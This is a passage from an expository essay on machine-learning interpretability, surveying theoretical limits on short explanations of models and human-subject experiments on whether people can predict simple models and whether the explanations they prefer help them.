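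Linear models show how a larger model can compute a smoother function than a smaller one. When there are exactly as many parameters as examples, usually only one setting of the parameters fits them all, and the resulting function may swing wildly between examples. With more parameters, many settings fit, and common training procedures find one with small weights, which tends to swing less. In Dubova and colleagues' terms, the larger model has more components but is not necessarily more flexible in practice. Keinath-Esmail and Louis mention evidence that neural networks are similarly biased toward functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, strongly enough to offset the much greater number of complex functions. A network with this bias can still be unreadable, since the smooth function may be spread over millions of weights.

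### Why a shortened explanation is wrong somewhere

People often explain a complicated model with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. Two lines are enough to prove that this has a cost:

1. Let g be an explanation that a computer can run, and suppose it is shorter than the shortest program for the model f.
2. If g agreed with f on every input, g would itself be a program for f, shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

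So g gives the wrong output for at least one input. The proof guarantees no more than that, and a single mistake may not matter. Suppose a model follows the apartment formula except that it outputs one dollar for any flat of exactly 83,521 square metres. The formula alone is shorter than the model, and it differs from the model only for a flat that nobody will ever build. Experiments have to measure how often real surrogates go wrong on new data.

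The proof also compares the explanation with the *shortest* program for the model, which may be much smaller than the model itself. A network with a billion weights might compute only the apartment formula, which would then explain its outputs perfectly. No method can calculate the length of the shortest program, called Kolmogorov complexity, in general, so researchers usually can't use this proof to show that a particular network has no short, exact explanation.

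Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, develops the argument into a general theory. Rao defines the smallest error that an explanation of a given length can achieve, and the shortest explanation that achieves a given error. An explanation with no error needs exactly as many bits as the shortest program for the model.

Rao also tries to show that the error must sometimes be large. The example is a function that assigns 0 or 1 by coin flip to each of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because an explanation could list the first 60 percent of the table and answer 0 for everything else. It would be wrong on about half of the remaining 40 percent, or 20 percent of all inputs. Rao's method of counting explanations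 does support the claim for explanations shorter than about 18 percent of the table, or roughly 189,000 bits. That is still a substantial limit, but it applies to random functions, and trained models are useful because they aren't random.

Rao uses the theory to derive a "trilemma" in which regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. The proof counts a function as understandable if the length of its shortest program is below some limit on human capacity. For models above that limit, it shows that an understandable explanation must have some error, but not that the error is large enough to matter. Rao also advises regulators who require explanations to say how much error is acceptable, on which inputs and for what purpose, and this advice doesn't depend on the error being large.

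Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related limit that covers chatbots and image generators, whose outputs are partly random. They call an explanation completely faithful only if a program can use it to calculate the probability of every output for every input. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

surprise + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the right output, given the input

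All three quantities are in bits, and the surprise and the complexity are averages. Surprise is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text. The inequality can be understood as a two-part code, in which someone who has the explanation and the input can specify the right output by adding about as many bits as the AI's surprise. The explanation and the added bits together make a program that produces the output from the input, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. If right answers take 5,000 bits on average and a good AI leaves 1,000 bits of surprise, a completely faithful explanation needs at least about 4,000 bits.

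That is only 500 characters of ordinary text. The minimum can never be much longer than the average output, because a program can always print the output itself. The limit is therefore weak for single short answers, but demanding for images or for long series of questions and answers taken together. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for a readable explanation, which is enough for an impossibility proof. They conclude that people will rarely want to give up performance or readability, and should instead aim to explain only the parts of a system's behavior that matter for its use.

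### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

Someone affected by a model's decision usually wants an answer to a particular question, not a description of the whole model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, therefore compare models by how long a computer needs to answer such questions. The models they compare take yes-or-no facts as input and give a yes-or-no decision.

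Suppose a lender gives three points for a steady job, two for savings, and one each for owning a home and having a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least four points. An applicant with all four scores seven. The smallest change that would reverse the decision is losing two of these, such as the job and the home. The smallest set of facts that guarantees approval also has two members, such as the job and the savings. Of the eight possible kinds of applicant with a steady job, seven get a loan.

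With four facts anyone can work this out, but with a hundred there are too many combinations to check one by one. In the table, "fast" means computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the entries marked "slow", nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The terms in brackets are the technical names for each kind of difficulty.

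| Question | Trees and decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse this decision? | Fast | Fast | Slow (NP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Slow (NP-complete) | Fast | Slower still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Does this particular set of facts guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | Slow (coNP-complete) |
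| How many of the possible cases get a yes? | Fast | Slow (#P-complete) | Slow (#P-complete) |

Neural networks come last or tie for last on every question, which fits the common view that they are hard to interpret. Whether trees or linear models do better depends on the question. Linear models do better on finding the smallest guaranteeing set, because a computer can take the facts with the most weight until the others can no longer change the decision. This doesn't work for a tree, where how much a fact matters depends on the branch. Counting is easier with a tree, since each leaf covers a known share of the cases and the computer only has to add up the shares for the leaves where the decision is yes. For a linear model, it has to count all the combinations of weights that reach the threshold. There is a shortcut if the weights are small whole numbers, as in the lending example, but not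 in general.

Combining even a fixed number of linear models can make finding the smallest guaranteeing set as hard as it is for a neural network, according to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025). But for a fixed number of trees, a computer can quickly find a guaranteeing set from which no fact can be dropped, though it may not be the smallest. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) treats the difficulty of explaining trees and rule lists as an open problem, even though anyone can inspect how they work.

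Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and their approach has limits. They measure a computer's time relative to the size of the model, which favors large models. By this measure, a computer can quickly count the yes cases in the parity tree because its time is proportional to the number of leaves, but the tree has a million of them. The results also concern the worst cases as models grow, so they are little help in judging whether a loan applicant would prefer a small tree or a small linear formula.

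### Short rules with long explanations

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so a short program can be impossible to follow. The essay *An Analogy for Interpretability* gives the example of a program that would play perfect chess by working through every possible continuation of the game, marking who wins at the end of each, and reasoning backwards to the best first move. One paragraph is enough to describe the program, but there are 20 possible first moves, 400 possible sequences of two and 8,902 of three, and no real computer could finish the calculation. The program has very low Kolmogorov complexity, but a reader who understands it completely still can't predict what it will play.

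In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, makes a related argument using the Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, and every other cell dies or stays dead. ARC estimates that describing these rules takes perhaps 200 bits.

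Suppose two distant parts of the grid become active one after the other far more often than they would by chance. The rules determine everything that happens on the grid, but reading them doesn't show why these two events are linked. The reason might be a glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid and activates both regions. Another regularity might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, and then the explanation would be longer than the rules. ARC says there is no limit to how much longer an explanation can be.

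This is consistent with the proof about surrogates, which sets a minimum length for reproducing all of a model's outputs. The 200-bit rules already reproduce all the outputs, while ARC is asking why one regularity occurs. The 250-cell pattern's Kolmogorov complexity could be modest, because a short program might find the pattern by running random grids until it appeared. But a person who wants to understand the regularity needs the pattern itself, not a program that would find it after a long search.

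ARC wants to know whether computers can find such explanations. It hopes that the search will take no more computation than finding and running the model, since gliders, for instance, appear on their own when the grid starts at random. ARC calls this plausible but unproven. It also expects that finding an explanation people can understand will be much harder than finding one at all. An explanation of a language model with 175 billion parameters could be smaller than the model and still far too large for anyone to read.

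### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

The compact-proofs method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi favor does account for running time, because it counts the computation an explanation saves. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on 151 small transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. Each transformer received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

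The networks turned out to work in a simple way. They take a weighted average of information about the four numbers, in which each step up in size multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4, and then copy the number that gets the most weight. The researchers used increasing amounts of this explanation to prove that the networks reach a certain accuracy. They measured the length of each proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it:

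| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the way the network combines its parts | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the effect of size on the weights | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is shorter because the computer can skip some inputs with four different numbers. The network averages, so if it gives the right answer on certain inputs with no more than three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. The third proof is shorter still because it treats all sufficiently small numbers alike and assumes the worst case for them.

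Proof length measures understanding only when combined with the strength of the guarantee. A very short proof can show that any network is right at least 0 percent of the time. Gross and colleagues also counted the numbers that each explanation leaves people to get by measuring the network. The count fell from about a billion for the first proof to 16,000 for the second and 8,000 for the third. More faithful explanations went with stronger guarantees even among proofs of the same length.

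A good explanation can still give a weak guarantee. Every explanation leaves out small effects that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the worst way they could combine. In one case, the largest error the proof allowed was many times the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise cancels out. They also say that their proofs revealed nothing surprising about the networks, which were far smaller than any in practical use.

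### The reader's own language

Compact proofs come closer to measuring understanding than a count of bits does, but they measure how much computation is saved. For a person, the constant in the invariance theorem is what they would have to learn before the description made sense. The word "parity" is enough for a programmer, but a child would first need a lesson on odd and even numbers. Rao's limit on human capacity is also a symbol in an equation, with no measured value.

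Mathematics alone can't determine how well people will understand a model. A decision tree for the parity of 20 bits needs 1,048,576 leaves, while a diagram with rejoining branches needs 39 questions. Yet a person using either one answers 20 questions to find a single output. The difference in size doesn't show which version would lead to fewer mistakes, or which would help more people notice that changing any one bit always reverses the answer. Finding out requires giving both versions to people and asking them to predict the output.

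## Experiments on whether people can predict simpler models better

If one group sees a small model and another sees a large one, their predictions are hard to compare, because the two models usually give different outputs and the small model's may just be easier to guess. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the outputs the same and changing only what people could see of the model. They assigned people to groups at random, so if one group predicted the model better by more than chance would explain, the presentation must have been the cause. They ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses before each one. The 3,800 participants were all recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

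### Two inputs or eight, visible or hidden

For the first experiment, the researchers fitted a linear model to real apartment sales on the Upper West Side of New York:

price in dollars = 350,000 × number of bathrooms + 1,000 × floor area in square feet − 260,000

They also built a version with eight inputs. It kept the weights for bathrooms and floor area and added bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances to the subway and a school. The two versions' predicted prices, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for all but one apartment in the experiment.

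The 1,250 participants were in five groups. In two groups, people could see the model's formula, which had two inputs for 248 people and eight inputs for 247. In two other groups, the weights were hidden, and 247 people had the two-input model while 256 had the eight-input model. The last 252 people had no model. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment.

Participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants with a model first guessed the model's output, which showed how well they could predict it. They then saw the actual output and estimated the sale price, and this estimate was used to measure how closely they followed the model.

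On the first ten apartments, people who saw the two-input formula predicted the model best. Their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than in the other three groups with a model, based on the reported test statistic. If the errors followed a bell curve, a typical member of this group would predict the model better than about four out of five people in the other three.

Seeing a formula didn't help in itself. People who saw the eight-input formula made the largest errors, even though every group had to guess the same outputs. By a similar conversion, the number of inputs accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in people's errors, whether people could see the formula for about 1 percent, and the interaction between the two for about 4 percent.

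People who could predict the model better didn't follow it more closely. The difference in how closely participants followed the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one was only about 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The researchers had planned the experiment to detect a difference of at least 50,000 dollars, so it could have missed a smaller one. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's output.

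A second experiment, with 750 new people, used prices divided by ten to bring them closer to typical American ones. The results were nearly the same, so unfamiliarity with New York prices doesn't explain them.

### Missing the model's mistakes

The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people notice when the model is badly wrong. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment. One of the two was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, and the model priced it at $1,190,000. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million.

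People who could see the formula were worse at catching the model's errors, though seeing it might be expected to help. On the invented apartment, they stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't see a formula, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The evidence from the real apartment is less consistent, because their estimates were further from the sale price but not significantly closer to the model's output. People with no model estimated the real apartment's price better than people with one. The second experiment had the same pattern.

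In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about any model, then revised their estimates after seeing its output. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the gap between a person's first estimate and the model's that the person closes. Someone who goes from $800,000 to $900,000 when the model predicts $1 million has a weight of 0.5. Again, people gave similar weight to the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. This time, seeing the formula didn't make people worse at catching the large errors.

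The researchers had two explanations for the harm in the earlier experiments. The numbers in the formula might have distracted people from the apartment itself, or people who could predict the inflated price might have written it down as their guess of the model's output and then stayed close to it. In the third experiment, participants had already studied each apartment and written down their own price.

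The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the first explanation. Participants saw only the two-input model and no longer guessed its output, so nobody wrote down an inflated price beforehand. For the two unusual apartments, half of the participants saw a red message that pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. One was the invented apartment from before. The other also had one bedroom and three bathrooms but only 350 square feet, and the model priced it at 1,140,000 dollars.

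As before, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated prices when there was no message, by roughly 0.35 standard deviations on both apartments. The guesses people wrote down in the earlier experiments therefore can't fully explain this. With the message, the difference disappeared on the first apartment. On the second, smaller apartment, it fell by about half, and the rest could be chance. This fits the idea that a visible formula draws attention away from the apartment, though the evidence is stronger for the first apartment.

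Predicting a model's output is therefore different from noticing that the output is wrong. The formula shows that each bathroom adds 350,000 dollars, but a reader still has to look at the number of bedrooms and realize that this makes no sense for a particular apartment. These results undermine the assumption that people who can predict a model's output will make better decisions with its help, but not the use of prediction to test whether they understand the model.

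### Counting the steps

The number of inputs is only a rough measure of how much work it takes to follow a model. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations, such as additions and comparisons, needed to get from an input to an output. In a decision tree, the count depends on the input. In one of their trees, one input takes 17 operations and another 32, because the second passes through twice as many branches.

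The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who said they had tried and who passed a simple arithmetic check. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with one hidden layer of three units, in random order. A logistic regression is a linear model that turns its total into a yes-or-no answer. They showed the trees as flowcharts and the other two models as worksheets with blanks for each multiplication and sum.

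Participants first worked out the model's answer for one input. The researchers then changed one number slightly and asked for the new answer, without providing blanks for a second calculation. A guess had a 50% chance of being right on each question.

| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
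| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The second question matters because people can fill in a worksheet without understanding it, like the clerk who works through a small network by hand. On the first question, people did about as well with the neural network as with logistic regression. On the second, after the change, they did significantly worse with the network. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers couldn't distinguish people's answers about the network from guessing.

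People clearly took longer as the number of operations rose, whichever type of model they were given. Accuracy clearly fell for decision trees, but there was no clear trend for logistic regression or neural networks, possibly because those two covered a narrower range of operation counts or because some people never understood the worksheets. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that accuracy falls as operations increase.

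Some people spent more than half an hour on a neural network, and participants consistently failed on the largest ones. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. But only the neural networks were that large, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the number of operations or something else about the networks caused the difficulty.

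The comparison between trees and the other models has a similar problem, because the trees appeared as diagrams and the others as arithmetic. Counting operations also treats easy and hard steps alike. Checking whether a number is above a threshold counts as one operation, and so does multiplying −218 by 0.2. The trees' advantage might shrink if a program did the multiplication for participants.

### New concepts cost more than repeated conditions

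Two explanations with the same number of steps can still differ in how hard they are to read. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which kinds of complexity slow people down. They used decision sets, which are lists of rules such as "rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables." They wrote the rules by hand to look like the output of a machine-learning system. The rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so participants could not answer from prior knowledge.

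Participants answered three types of question about the rules. They chose a suitable recommendation themselves, checked someone else's recommendation, or decided whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers ran three experiments with foods and three with medicines, and in each they varied one kind of complexity:

| Change to the rules | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, foods |
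|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Giving the concepts names | 13.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more rule | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

A concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules. Going from one concept to five added about 20 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added about 10. Concepts had statistically significant effects with both foods and medicines. Length had significant effects in only one of the two settings, and repeating a condition had no significant effect in either.

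Lage and colleagues found that people were slower when a set of rules used names for concepts than when it spelled the concepts out. For example, the rules might define "gloomy" as "rainy and grumpy" and then use "gloomy" each time, or they might write out "rainy and grumpy" in every rule. The researchers had expected the names to save time.

This is experimental evidence that a shorter description isn't always easier to use. Defining a recurring phrase once and then referring to it by name shortens a description, but the reader has to find the definition and remember it. The researchers suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Readers also had little chance to benefit from learning a name, since each question was about a different alien. A doctor who uses the same concept every day might well save time by having a name for it.

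None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably handled harder rules by taking longer. The researchers also kept only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. The results describe people who could already use such rules and may understate how often complexity causes mistakes for other people.

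People also did worse when asked whether a change in the facts would alter the answer than when asked to work out an answer in the first place. They typically took 9 to 21 seconds longer and made more mistakes. The harder question matches one of Räz's two tests, working out the effect of a change.

### A formula for interpretability

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tried to predict which mathematical formulas people would understand, so that a training program could look for those formulas directly. They generated 1,000 formulas at random and asked about them in an online survey, which they sent to university departments and posted on Reddit and Twitter.

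Each of the 334 respondents answered eight multiple-choice questions. Four asked for a formula's output or its graph. The other four asked how the formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether its output stays within limits. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers grouped similar formulas together and gave each group a score, the share of correct answers multiplied by average confidence. They had 73 groups with at least ten answers each, and fitted this equation to them:

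score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃

The score is a percentage. Here ℓ is the total number of variables, constants and operations, n₁ is the number of operations, n₂ is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, such as square roots and sines, and n₃ is the number of times one such operation directly follows another.

The apartment formula from the beginning has two variables, three constants and four operations, so its score is 79.1 − 0.2 × 9 − 0.5 × 4, or 75.3. The formula sin(√x) has one variable and two operations, but neither operation is basic arithmetic and one is applied to the result of the other. Its score is 79.1 − 0.6 − 1.0 − 6.8 − 4.5, or 66.2. The equation therefore predicts that people will do worse with the much shorter formula. The total number of parts has the smallest weight of the four, although it is the usual measure of a formula's simplicity.

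The researchers tested the equation on each group after fitting it to the others. It was a moderate fit, explaining about 54 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.545), with an average error of 26 percent. The four quantities overlap because every operation adds to a formula's size, so their separate weights are less certain than the overall pattern.

Virgolin and colleagues multiplied correctness by confidence, so a formula's score falls when people answer correctly but hesitantly. They also combined questions about a formula's outputs with questions about its general behavior, although the outputs may be easy to calculate even when the general behavior is hard to describe. Because the formulas were random, the equation doesn't account for what the variables mean, and the apartment formula gets the same score with or without its labels.

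The researchers then used the equation to guide a program that searches for formulas to fit data. For a similar balance between accuracy and interpretability, the program found formulas at least as accurate as those from a search that only minimized size. The researchers also call these formulas "arguably more interpretable". A stricter test would be to give the formulas to new people and ask them for predictions.

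### Newer studies, experts and larger models

More recent work also found that people don't necessarily rely on a model more when they can see how it works. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals with the help of a generalized additive model. Some participants first saw the model's curve for each input, such as temperature or time of day. Among those who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9 percent of the people who saw the curves chose it and 60.2 percent of the others did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

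Permission to adjust the model's output by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1 to 73.9 percent. People who saw the curves made errors that were about 7 bikes smaller on average, but this difference wasn't significant either. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect that small reliably, so seeing the curves may still have helped a little. They didn't ask anyone to predict the model's output, so their results are about whether people relied on the model, not whether the curves helped people understand it.

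Some newer experiments do test prediction, but they are small. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes an additive model in which an input's effect can depend on conditions. In its user study, 25 people answered five warm-up questions about such a model and got 83 percent right. They later answered questions about a rival model, but always in the same order, so practice could have affected the comparison. In the *ReShap* (2026) study, 50 people used a decision tree to predict its next move in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Everyone had the same tree, so the study can measure how well people predict it but not whether they would predict a different kind of model better.

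In all these experiments, people worked with models small enough to fit on a few screens. For larger models, researchers give people an explanation and test whether it improves their predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs this test with both people and language models as predictors. Studies with people are hard to scale up, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes, and researchers increasingly use language models instead of people. This makes the experiments cheaper, but a description may be easy for a language model to use and hard for a person.

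The results may not carry over to experts either. Most participants were paid online workers who were new to the model and had little reason to study it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, by contrast, were looking for the model's errors when they designed their experiment. They could see that the model added $350,000 to its predicted price for each bathroom, and they used this to find apartments that it would overprice. They say that such cases would have been harder to find if the model had been hidden. The visible formula therefore helped the researchers predict where the model would make errors, even though it made participants worse at noticing them.

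## Experiments on whether the explanations people prefer are the useful ones

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than testing whether they can use it to predict what a model will do. But asking can replace that test only if people tend to like the explanations that help them. Psychologists have measured one such preference, for explanations with fewer causes, quite precisely.

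### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to imagine they were doctors on an alien planet. One alien has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. The students had to choose the most satisfying explanation. When they weren't told how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose Tritchet's syndrome alone.

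That is a sensible choice if the three diseases are about equally common, since an alien is then less likely to have two of them than one. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many aliens had each disease. The disease that explained both symptoms always affected 50 aliens, while the numbers for the other two varied. In one group, they affected 268 and 280 aliens. If the diseases are independent, about 268 × 280 / 750 = 100 aliens have both, so the pair is twice as likely as the single disease. Most students in that group still chose the single disease. Here are the results for five of the eight groups, each with 18 students:

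| Likelihood of the pair compared with the single disease | Students who chose the single disease |
|---|---|
| One-fifteenth as likely | 94% |
| 1.1 times as likely | 89% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 61% |
| Twice as likely | 67% |
| Ten times as likely | 39% |

Lombrozo estimated from all eight groups that the pair of diseases had to be about four times as likely as the single disease before students were evenly split between them (95 percent confidence interval 2.3 to 6).

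Most students could have done the calculation, since 69 percent solved a similar problem when asked. Only 17 percent of a new group chose the single disease after being told that about 73 aliens had both diseases, compared with 61 percent of those who had to work out the number themselves. People seem to judge probability by simplicity when they haven't calculated it.

The choice may also have affected how students remembered the evidence. In another experiment, they saw test results for a series of aliens and later estimated how common each disease was. About 7 percent of the aliens had the disease that explained both symptoms. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as this single disease, students who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19 percent on average, compared with 8 percent among those who had chosen the pair.

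Later work shows that the preference for simple explanations depends on how the causes are connected. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes counting all the causes in an explanation from counting only the unexplained ones. If Morad's disease had caused the Humel infection, for example, Treda's symptoms would have two causes, but only Morad's disease would be unexplained. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults that measured simplicity by the number of unexplained causes. People strongly preferred one cause to two when there were two independent effects, as in Treda's case. The preference was modest when two causes jointly produced a single effect, and under a third causal structure people preferred the more complex explanation.

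In experiments by Zemla and colleagues, people often favored complex explanations, which gave several mechanisms for a single event. The Psychonomic Society's commentary on this work, *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*, suggests that people have learned that such events often have multiple causes. On that view, people's preferences reflect their beliefs about the world. Those beliefs may be sound for diseases, but they are poor evidence of how many inputs a trained model relies on.

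### Longer rules and shorter highlights

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) showed online workers pairs of rules produced by machine-learning programs and asked which rule seemed more plausible. The workers compared single rules, not whole models, and the two rules in a pair usually covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible by its smell alone, while the long one required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

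Participants made 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules. For rules about traffic accidents and movie ratings, length made no clear difference. For rules about mushrooms and the quality of life in cities, people tended to prefer the longer rule. The correlation between length and plausibility was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

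Part of this effect may come from misreading "and." Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party doesn't expect every guest to be both. A person who reads a rule that way will think each extra condition makes it cover more cases, when it covers fewer. The researchers repeated the experiment with screening questions that people could answer correctly only if they understood "and" to mean that both conditions must hold. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, where the correlation was 0.28. The new questions also screened out many more people, 44 percent instead of 13 percent for mushrooms, so the participants in the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

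These workers' preference may not conflict with that of Lombrozo's students, although it looks like the opposite. A second disease is one more thing that must have happened to Treda, whereas a further condition in a rule can look like more evidence that the mushroom is safe. Prior knowledge may matter too. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an earlier study by Allahyari and Lavesson, in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand for labor, a subject they probably knew well, and smaller ones easier for contact lenses, which they probably didn't know well.

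People can also give too little weight to sample size when they judge a rule. In another experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants how often each rule about films was right and how many films it covered. One rule predicted that English-language films are bad, and it was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52 percent. Another predicted this only for English-language films from 2010 and was right for 29 of 55, or 53 percent. The 52 percent figure is far more reliable because it comes from a larger sample. But participants' preferences followed the percentages and showed no clear relationship to the number of films.

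Sinha, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, studied explanations that give each word in a sentence a weight for how much it mattered to a model. If the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, they measure the explanation's complexity as

S = −(w₁ log₂ w₁ + w₂ log₂ w₂ + …)

An explanation that puts all its weight on one word scores 0. An explanation that divides its weight equally scores 1 if it uses two words and 2 if it uses four.

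Three annotators compared pairs of these explanations for movie reviews. For each pair, they chose which explanation was simpler (highlighted fewer words), which stressed the words they would have looked at, and which was easier to make sense of. They agreed closely about which was simpler, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 between annotators, but much less about which was easier to make sense of (0.23 to 0.32). Their choices on these two questions were only weakly correlated (0.27), which Sinha and colleagues call a moderate preference for simplicity.

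A simple explanation also doesn't mean the case was simple. For 67 of 72 models, the researchers found no reliable link between how complex the model's explanation was and how much people disagreed about the right label for the sentence. A reader who sees one highlighted word may think the decision was easy even when people disagree about it.

Simpler explanations tended to highlight the words that people had marked as reasons, but the strength of this link depended on how the researchers combined different people's marks. With the strictest method, the average correlation was 0.70, compared with 0.10 when they shuffled the marks at random. With the loosest, it was 0.27, barely above the 0.23 for shuffled marks. The most accurate models tended to have more complex explanations, and the researchers advise against optimizing explanations for simplicity.

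### Whether the explanations people like help them predict

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected ratings and predictions from the same 32 undergraduates, all of whom had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and another used tabular data about individuals to classify whether each earned more than 50,000 dollars a year.

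The researchers tested five kinds of explanation. **LIME** makes many slightly altered versions of an input, runs the model on them and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model is meant to approximate the original model only near that input. **Anchor** gives a rule, and whenever the rule applies, the model is very likely to give the same output. The **prototype** method shows the most similar case the model has stored, and the **decision boundary** method shows a series of edits that would reverse the output. The **composite** explanation combines all four.

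The forward test had four steps:

1. A student studied 16 examples with the right answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. The student predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The student studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The student predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The gain from step 2 to step 4 measures how much the explanations helped. Students couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. The model was right on half of the inputs, so knowing the right answers didn't help students predict its outputs.

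In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original output. For example, the model classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed a few other words. LIME showed that "funny" and "moment" had pushed the output towards positive, and both words were still there. Students correctly predicted that the output would stay the same in five of six answers with an explanation from LIME or the prototype method, up from three of six without one.

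The table gives the average gain across both tests, in percentage points, and the average rating, from 1 to 7, of how well the explanation showed the reasons for the output.

| Explanation | Gain, tabular data | Rating, tabular data | Gain, reviews | Rating, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.3 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Anchor | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Prototype | 1.7 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Decision boundary | 5.3 | 4.6 | −1.9 | 3.9 |
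| Composite | 0.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

Only LIME's gain on the tabular data is statistically significant, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 20 points. Without explanations, students correctly predicted about 71 percent of the outputs on those data. The composite explanation had the second-highest rating on the tabular data but almost no measured gain. The prototype method had the lowest rating there. Yet when the researchers combined the two kinds of data, it was the only method that clearly helped on the counterfactual test, by 9.5 points. It didn't help on the forward test.

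Hase and Bansal also checked whether students were more often right about a case when they had rated its explanation highly, and found no evidence that they were. On the reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points, so a modest link is still possible. LIME on the tabular data had the highest rating and the largest gain, so the highest-rated explanation is sometimes the most useful.

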